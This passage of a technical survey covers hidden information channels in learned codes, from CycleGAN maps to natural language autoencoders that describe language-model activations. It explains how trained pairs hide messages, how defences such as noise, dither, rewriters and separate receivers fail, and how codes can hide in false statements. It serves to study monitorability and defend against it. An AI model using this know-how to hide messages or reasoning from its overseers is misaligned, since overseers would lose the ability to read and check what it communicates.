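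The limit applies only to procedures that assume nothing about the distribution, so a tester can avoid it by choosing the inputs. Suppose the tester puts 1,000 random binary digits into each input, and a decoder recovers all of them in each of 100 fresh trials. With 99% confidence, the decoder's success rate is at least 95.5%, so by Fano's inequality the network sends more than 950 bits. This is why watermark researchers can easily measure messages of hundreds or thousands of bits. But the result covers only the planted digits, and a network may treat the natural details of its inputs differently.

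When the input distribution is unknown, McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating H(X) and H(X | Z) separately and subtracting the second from the first. Each estimate tends to be too high, so the difference can be too high or too low, but it can reach realistic values when the true information is large.

### Upper bounds and how loose they get

A tester who knows how much noise the encoder adds can replace the learned score in InfoNCE with the true probability p(z | x). Poole and colleagues show that the result is still a lower bound on the mutual information between input and code, and that leaving the matching input out of the average in the denominator turns it into an upper bound. The two bounds work well for codes that carry a few bits, but if the codes for K inputs barely overlap, the lower bound stays at log₂ K while the upper bound becomes very large. Deterministic networks have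 no noise to put into the formula, so the tester has to count states instead.

A tester can also apply the Gaussian channel formula to measured signals. Tai did this to test a theorem about vision-language-action models under attack:

capability + robustness ≤ H(A*) + I(X; X̃)

Capability is the information that the model's action holds about the action A* an expert would take. Robustness is the information that the action under attack holds about the action without an attack, minus a correction that was close to zero in practice. X is the original image and X̃ is the altered one. The proof uses the data processing inequality, which implies that the actions can't share more information than the two images they came from.

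Tai evaluated the right-hand side by splitting the variation among images into independent directions and summing ½ ln(1 + λ/σ²) over them, where λ is the variance of the images in one direction and σ² is the variance of the attacker's changes. The table gives typical results for changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. The second row follows from the size of the output and is not from Tai. Each action is seven numbers with 256 levels each, so it holds at most 56 bits, or 38.8 nats, and neither capability nor robustness can exceed that amount.

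| Quantity | Nats |
|---|---|
| Capability plus robustness, as measured | 8 |
| Limit from counting possible actions | 78 |
| Limit from the image encoder's output | 86 to 142 |
| Limit from the pixels, using measured variances | 3,900 |
| Limit from the pixels, treating all directions alike | 118,000 |

The two pixel bounds exceed the measured side by factors of about 500 and 15,000. They include every detail of the image that survives the attack, although hardly any of that detail can affect seven numbers. A tester should therefore apply the formula as close to the narrowest point as possible. Counting states there may give a better limit without the formula.

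Tai found no violation of the theorem in 308 tests, but the margins were so wide that a violation was very unlikely. The pixel figures are also less certain than they look, because the Gaussian formula assumes that the noise is independent of the signal, whereas an attacker computes each change from the image. If a given image always receives the same change and no two images become identical after being altered, the altered image still identifies the original, so no information is lost.

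The measured value of 8 nats is also uncertain. On the same 5,000 pairs of actions, MINE estimated capability at 0.02 to 0.38 nats, depending on the set of tasks, while a histogram method gave 2.68 to 9.04. MINE's estimates of robustness were negative, which is impossible for mutual information. The histogram estimates may be too high, because 5,000 pairs can fill only a fraction of the 256 × 256 cells and chance patterns then look like dependence. Tai corrected for this bias, but the correction may not remove all of it.

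### One activation among 1,000

Chalnev's natural language autoencoder, from *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, makes a good worked example. It described each of 1,000 activations in 128 tokens, and the original nearest to the reconstruction was the right one 95.7% of the time. If the candidates are equally likely, Fano's inequality gives

log₂ 1,000 − h(0.043) − 0.043 × log₂ 999 = 9.97 − 0.26 − 0.43 ≈ 9.3 bits

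This test could measure at most 9.97 bits, the result for a perfect score, however much the texts carried. Counting the possible sequences of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 gives an upper limit of about 2,100 bits, so the true figure is between 9.3 and 2,100 bits.

A description with a rough topic and the right last word could supply ten bits, so Chalnev writes that the result mostly confirms that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good. Other tests showed that the descriptions were often poor. GPT-5 used them to answer yes-or-no questions about the original texts, and a linear probe answered the same questions from the activations. GPT-5 was right 72.5% of the time about whether a text was positive, and the probe was right 88.5% of the time. On a question about the text's language, GPT-5 was right 50.7% of the time and the probe 99.5%. If yes and no are equally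 common, GPT-5's answer to the language question provides almost zero bits and the probe's about 0.95.

The number of bits the texts send therefore needs to be measured separately from the number a reader can get from them. The 9.3 bits measure what the trained receiver gets, and GPT-5's answers measure what an outside reader gets. The probe measures neither, because it reads the activation before the sender has described it. To test whether a description carries the language in a form that GPT-5 misses, one could run the probe on the receiver's reconstruction. If the probe can identify the language there, the description must contain that information.

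### Four interventions on the code

To find which features of a message carry information, a tester can change one feature at a time and measure how much the receiver's error rises. Bounds on the number of bits don't show this. To interpret the rise, the tester can compare the new error with the receiver's error on the original message and its error on a message written for a different input.

| Intervention | If the receiver does worse | If it does not |
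|---|---|---|
| Change the code by less than a reader would notice | It depends on detail outside the legible content, or is merely fragile | It doesn't need that detail, but may use a coarser code |
| Rewrite the code and keep its meaning | It depends on wording, order or format, or the rewrite lost some meaning | It doesn't need those choices, but may use a code in false statements |
| Replace the receiver with an independent one | The pair has a private code, or the new receiver is a worse reader | The code is not private to the pair, but the new receiver may share it |
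| Change one claim at a time | The receiver relies on the claim; if the claim is false, the words may be a code | It ignores the claim, or the score is too coarse to register it |

For the first intervention, the tester can add noise to images and lists of numbers, like the noise that ruined CycleGAN's reconstructions, and can change the spacing or punctuation of text. To check whether the original receiver is just fragile, the tester can train a new one on the altered codes. If the new receiver does as well as the original did on unaltered codes, the altered codes still carry the information, and the original receiver was only unused to them.

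Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried the second intervention on a released sender and receiver for Qwen2.5-7B, using another model to rewrite the descriptions without changing their meaning. The typical rewrite moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction from another conversation's description, while shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%. This is good evidence against a code in the choice of words, at least for typical descriptions. But 5% of the rewrites moved the reconstruction by more than 25%, and reading those rewrites did not show why. The rewriting model also came from the same family as the sender and receiver, so it may share some of their tendencies.

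For the third, Denamganaï cites an experiment by Audrey Anurin, who gave one model's descriptions to a receiver trained for another model. The descriptions remained usable, but performance fell by an amount equal to 20% to 60% of the gain from joint training. Checking whether true claims still help the new receiver, as Dingeto did, would help distinguish private codes from ordinary differences between the models.

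The fourth intervention needs a sensitive measure. In one of Denamganaï's descriptions, changing "trademark" to "copyright" made a single claim false. Edits of this kind increased the reconstruction's error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. The original description scored higher than a version with one false claim in 60.2% of comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 points and 50% expected by chance. It scored higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. A receiver can therefore identify an activation reliably even though its score barely changes when one claim is made false, so an edit that leaves the score nearly unchanged is weak evidence that the receiver doesn't use the claim.

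A claim edit is more informative if it has a predictable effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation just before it completed a rhyme with "rabbit", and changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout. They ran both versions through the receiver and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". This result would have been unlikely if "rabbit" had been an arbitrary label in a private code.

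### Why failure to decode does not show absence

Descriptions and similarity scores, like the earlier failed probes, can miss information that is present. Chalnev recorded activations just before the model answered multiplication problems. For two-digit answers, none of the 50 descriptions gave the right number, and only 52% contained its first digit. A linear probe on the same activations identified the first digit every time. Denamganaï found a similar gap in the receiver's output. The usual similarity score ranked original descriptions above superficially altered ones 53.3% of the time, barely better than chance, while a small trained probe using the same output did so 90.3% of the time.

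If the lower bound is zero, the network could therefore be sending any amount of information up to the upper bound, which is still about 2,100 bits for a text of 128 tokens.

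## Narrowing a hidden channel

A remedy can destroy a hidden code without closing the channel that carried it. Noise of about three brightness levels ruined the code in CycleGAN's maps, but the two networks had trained without noise, so training had not rewarded a robust code. Networks that train with the noise can learn a different code. The channel's remaining capacity limits how much the new code can carry, and for images this limit is high.

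### What three levels of noise leave behind

At 42 dB, the root-mean-square change to an image is about 2.03 levels, the square root of the 4.1 limit on the MSE. If the system then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 levels, the formula for a noisy channel gives

½ log₂(1 + (2.03/3)²) ≈ 0.27 bits per value

or about 53,000 bits for the 196,608 values of a 256 by 256 colour image. The bound without noise was 602,000 bits. The noise therefore removes more than 90% of the room, but the rest could still hold the 20-digit binary number from the toy case, which takes 20 bits, over 2,600 times.

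The noisy-channel coding theorem, Shannon's result that a suitable code can make errors as rare as we like at any rate below capacity, explains why noise does not simply make the message unreadable. In the image, the sender can move the picture up to 898 units from the original, and the noise then moves it about 1,330 units in a random direction. The result lies about 1,605 units from the original, because the two movements are almost exactly at right angles. To tell two messages apart, the receiver needs their clouds of noise not to overlap. The number of clouds that fit is roughly

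(1,605/1,330)^196,608 ≈ 2^53,000

Shannon proved that codes chosen at random come close to this number.

Even a crude code can use some of the channel's capacity. Suppose the sender encodes each bit in 31 values of a plain grey image, moving each value up or down by 2 levels in a fixed pattern for a 1 and in the reverse pattern for a 0. The receiver multiplies each value's difference from grey by the sign in the pattern for a 1, then adds the 31 results. The signal comes to 62 for a 1 or −62 for a 0, and the noise to about 3 × √31, or 17. The receiver misreads about one bit in 10,000, and the image carries about 6,300 bits.

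The figure of 53,000 bits assumes that the noise is Gaussian, fresh for every image and independent of the picture. It also assumes that the receiver knows the original picture or that the sender allows for it. The calculation ignores the rounding and clipping that happen when software saves an image, which can only lower the capacity. The theorem also assumes ideal codes and unlimited computing power, and it doesn't imply that training will find such codes. The trained watermarking pairs described earlier fell far short of their bounds, so 53,000 bits is an upper limit, and a trained network may hide far less.

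Stronger noise lowers the ceiling, but the picture suffers long before the channel closes.

| Noise (levels) | Bits left at 42 dB |
|---|---|
| 3 | 53,000 |
| 7.7 | 9,500 |
| 24 | 1,000 |
| 170 | 20 |

These limits are guaranteed only if the system enforces the 42 dB limit and keeps adding noise after training. CycleGAN does not enforce a limit on changes. If the pair doubled the size of its signal, to 36 dB, the capacity with three levels of noise would rise to about 147,000 bits. Without an enforced limit, the only firm bound would be the brightness range, which allows about 1.06 million bits at that noise level, including the legible content.

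### Rounding with a random offset

Rounding limits the number of states, so it sets a bound that no training can exceed. But this bound applies to the whole code, not only the hidden part. If software rounds every brightness value to a multiple of 10, 26 levels remain, and the image can still carry about 924,000 bits.

A sender can also exploit values near the points where rounding switches from one level to the next. Suppose each value is rounded to the nearest 10, and the sender may move it by at most 2 beforehand. A value of 100 always rounds to 100, but the sender can use a value of 105 to send one bit by moving it to 103, which rounds to 100, or to 107, which rounds to 110.

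Random dither removes this advantage. The system adds a random offset between −5 and 5 to each value before rounding. A value of 107 then becomes 110 only 70% of the time, and 103 becomes 110 30% of the time, so the choice between them conveys 1 − h(0.3) = 0.12 bits. But dither also lets some choices convey information that plain rounding would erase. With dither, 102 becomes 110 one time in five, and 98 becomes 90 equally often, so the choice between them conveys 0.2 bits instead of none. Audio engineers use dither because it preserves faint detail in the same way.

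Dither therefore makes rounding behave more like noise of a known size, wherever a value lies. It works only if the offsets are drawn anew each time and neither network has access to them. If the receiver has the offset, the choice between 103 and 107 conveys 0.4 bits, and if the sender has it too, it can again search for values near a threshold. Plain rounding is safer for a code like the toy system's, because it turns 11.18105 into 11 every time. Dither turns it into 12 about 18% of the time, so a receiver that gets many copies can estimate the decimals from the average.

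### Charging for bits

The KL penalty described earlier discourages sending information but sets no fixed cap. It applies equally to legible and hidden bits, so training drops whichever bits help the receiver least. Suppose 100 bits of road detail in a map each lower the loss by 0.05, and 20 hidden bits about roof dots each lower it by 0.10. With a penalty of 0.07 per bit, training removes the road detail and keeps the dots. The minimal concept bottleneck model avoids this by penalizing only information beyond the named concept, but it requires labels for the legitimate content.

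A length limit is a cruder rate limit, but it still caps how much a sender can transmit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a sender with fewer than 500 tokens can't copy a longer input word for word, which would otherwise be an easy way to get a good reconstruction. Their descriptions still quote some sentences verbatim.

A length limit also discourages useless text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment in which Claude was asked to weave a love of Carthage into every summary in the warm start. After 100 steps of joint training, only 9% of the descriptions mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. The 150-token limit probably helped, but a length limit doesn't stop a code that is useful enough to justify the tokens it takes up.

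### Defending the cycle loss

Bashkirova and colleagues tested two defences on CycleGAN. The first adds Gaussian noise to the generated image before the second network rebuilds the original. For maps and driving scenes, the noise had a standard deviation of about 7.7 levels, the smallest amount that made details such as road texture disappear from the reconstructions. Adding noise to a network's input has much the same effect as penalising large changes in its output for small changes in its input, so the second network also becomes less able to amplify a faint signal.

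The second defence adds another discriminator. It receives an original photograph and its reconstruction together, in random order, and predicts which is the reconstruction. The ordinary discriminators don't get to compare the two directly.

The table shows how much the reconstruction error rose in the palette test described earlier. A smaller rise means less reliance on slight colour deviations. The last column gives the receiver's sensitivity to added noise.

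| Training | Rise, driving scenes | Rise, Google Maps | Noise sensitivity, Google Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.4 | 21.8 | 251 |
| Added noise | 9.2 | 12.3 | 222 |
| Guessing discriminator | 11.4 | 7.5 | 235 |

Both defences reduced the reliance on hidden detail, but neither eliminated it, and the pair still hid road markings under the second. The average per-class accuracy of translations on Google Maps also rose slightly, from 23.3% to about 24% under either defence, so the hidden code had apparently been displacing some legible content.

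The comparison somewhat overstates how well the defences work, because most of the defended networks also trained with a weaker cycle loss, which gives less reward for hiding anything. In the driving scenes, the two cycle terms had weights of 10 and 10 in the standard version, 5 and 3 with noise, and 1.5 and 1 with the extra discriminator. Only the Google Maps run with noise kept the original weights, and there the rise shrank by a little under half while the sensitivity to noise barely changed. This is roughly the result expected from a pair that had partly adapted, although palette replacement also disturbs harmless details such as soft edges.

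Other researchers filter out the fine texture. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) splits the generated image into coarse and fine patterns and passes on only the coarse ones, which improved the segmentation of cell nuclei in microscope images. A trained pair can answer by moving its signal into the patterns that remain. Suppose a filter keeps one sixteenth of the patterns and the system adds three levels of noise. A sender that puts its whole 42 dB allowance into the surviving patterns can make each of them sixteen times as strong in power. The capacity is then

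(196,608/16) × ½ log₂(1 + 16 × 4.1/9) ≈ 18,700 bits

so removing 94% of the patterns removes only about 65% of the capacity.

The most direct defence is to stop training the network on an impossible task, recovering a detailed image from a simpler one. Wu and colleagues list systems that drop the cycle loss from the detailed image to the simpler one and back. The channel's capacity stays the same, but training no longer rewards using it.

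### Giving the extra information its own route

StegoGAN (Wu et al., 2024) still requires the network to reconstruct details that the translated image should not contain, but gives it an explicit channel for carrying them. In one task, which translates between maps and aerial photographs, ordinary CycleGAN training hides the maps' place names in the generated photographs. When translating photographs into maps, the network also learns to add made-up place names, because all the real maps have names on them.

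In StegoGAN, a small extra network scores each internal feature of the map between 0 and 1, according to whether it has a counterpart in photographs. Features with a counterpart go into the generated photograph, and the others go directly to the network that rebuilds the map. Weak noise on the photograph discourages hiding information in it, and a penalty on the scores keeps most information out of the direct route. In use, the network that draws maps from photographs receives only a photograph, but during training it also receives the features without a counterpart from real maps, so it doesn't need to invent place names to get its maps past the discriminator.

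On French maps, 66.1% of StegoGAN's pixels were within two levels of the correct value, compared with 15.1% for CycleGAN and 54.5% for the next best method. On brain scans, the share of pixels that wrongly showed a tumour fell from 21.9 to 1.1 in 10,000. On Google Maps, StegoGAN drew no false highways, no matter how many of the training maps contained highways.

The penalty on the extra route needs tuning. With a weight of 0.3, 41.7% of the Google Maps pixels were within five levels of the correct value. With 0.1, too much information took the extra route, and the figure fell to 11.0%. With 0.6, the network barely used the route, and false highways returned in 19 of every 10,000 pixels. The route also carries more than lettering. In the version that drew the best French maps, the scores marked 81% of the lettering, but only 26% of the marked area was lettering.

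StegoGAN was designed to prevent invented objects, and Wu and colleagues did not measure how much hidden information remained in the photographs. Their noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 1.3 levels on CycleGAN's usual scale, which leaves room for nearly 180,000 bits at 42 dB. The design probably reduces hiding because the open channel it adds is easier to use. It can't limit what the receiver learns, because the open channel has a large capacity by any measure.

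Later work has mostly focused on the problem of invented objects. *FlowEO* (2025) trains StegoGAN as a baseline for adapting satellite images. *Bridging Day and Night* (Li, Tan and Tan, 2026) turns daytime street scenes into night scenes. Its discriminator also labels objects, so it can detect traffic lights or cars that were not in the original. The resulting images improved the precision of object detection by 15.5% overall and by 31.7% for classes such as traffic lights.

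### Rewriting the message during training

For text, rewriting is the counterpart of adding noise. A 2026 proposal would place an unrelated language model, or one chosen at random from several, between the two halves of a natural language autoencoder. This model rewords each description, and the receiver gets only the new version, so anything the rewording removes can't raise the sender's reward. The rewriter is easy to add to the existing method because reinforcement learning needs only the final score, not a gradient through the rewriter. The main drawback is the extra computation. Bazzani and Mossing trained for 500 steps with batches of 256, and the same schedule would require at least 128,000 rewrites per run.

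The rewriter is a noisy channel, so the coding theorem applies again. If it reverses each of the 30 free choices of wording in the reply one time in five, each choice still carries 1 − h(0.2) = 0.28 bits, and a pair that trains against this rewriter could in principle send about 8 bits instead of 30. Only a rewriter that ignores the original wording completely would reduce this to zero. Using several unrelated rewriters helps because a code has to survive all of them.

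Codes carried by a message's meaning are a bigger gap, because a faithful rewriter preserves false statements and any code in them. All 17.5 bits in the five details of Dingeto's synthetic stories would still reach the receiver. Training a sender and receiver against a rewriter might even push them from codes in wording towards codes in false statements, which are harder to detect. Zhou and May (2026) report in *Conceptual Steganography* that some hidden information survives meaning-preserving rewriting, and that a rewriter aware of the scheme closes much of that channel.

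Nobody appears to have published a test of the proposal on a natural language autoencoder. Bazzani and Mossing made four changes to the training method, none of which involves a rewriter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and Denamganaï rewrote descriptions only after training. Their results suggest that the wording of current systems contains little code to remove, but don't show what a pair would learn if a rewriter reworded its message at every training step.

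A good test would measure both sides of the trade. *Preventing Language Models from hiding their reasoning* sets out one design, in which a sender hides random bits in an answer, a defender rewrites it, and a decoder tries to recover the bits. A judge also scores the answers, since a rewriter that ruins them is no use. Anwar and colleagues offer a measure that doesn't require planted bits:

1 − (outsider's gain from the message) / (receiver's gain from the message)

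If a message raises the receiver's accuracy by 40 points and a comparable outsider's by 10, the result is 0.75. A successful rewriter should lower this figure without lowering the outsider's gain. The tester should also keep one rewriter out of training, because a pair trained with a rewriter will pass a test that uses the same one.

### Training the receiver apart

A receiver that never trains with the sender can't learn the sender's private code. Training them separately reduces what the receiver can use, but it doesn't change the mutual information between the input and the message. Denamganaï mentions a related method from research on cooperative games, called Off-Belief Learning. It trains agents to send signals that carry only their grounded meaning, so that partners they haven't trained with can understand them. Natural language autoencoders have no equivalent step.

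Bashkirova and colleagues tested two defenses with a separately trained receiver. They trained an image translator on correctly matched pairs, then used it to recover the labeled regions from street scenes that CycleGAN had generated from label maps. The overlap between the recovered regions and the correct ones rose from 0.203 to 0.230 when CycleGAN had trained with noise, and to 0.208 when it had trained with the guessing discriminator. The defended networks had therefore encoded slightly more of the scene in a form that a separately trained network could read.

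Keeping the receiver fixed makes the reconstruction worse, because joint training also teaches the receiver legitimate things about the sender's style. It also doesn't rule out hidden codes, because the sender can still find odd inputs, like the altered maps of Chu and colleagues, or use conventions that the two already share. Rotating among receivers from different model families makes both harder. RECAP instead makes chosen facts easier to read in the model that the pair describes, which reduces the benefit of a private code.

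The remedies compare as follows.

| Remedy | Hard bound? | Effect on legitimate content | Known way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | Yes, if the system also limits signal strength and keeps the noise on | Blurs fine detail | The pair spreads out or strengthens its signal |
| Rounding | Yes, log₂ N bits for N states | Removes fine gradations | Hidden bits use the remaining states |
| Rounding with dither | Yes, the same bound | Adds random errors | The receiver averages copies or knows the offsets |
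| Rate penalty | No, only a measured average | Removes whatever helps the receiver least | Useful hidden bits are worth their price |
| Rewriting by an unrelated model | No | May lose or distort details | Codes in meaning, including false statements |
| Separate receiver | No | Lowers reconstruction quality | Shared conventions and specially crafted inputs |
| Explicit extra route | No | Fewer invented objects, if well tuned | Too much information takes the route, or too little |
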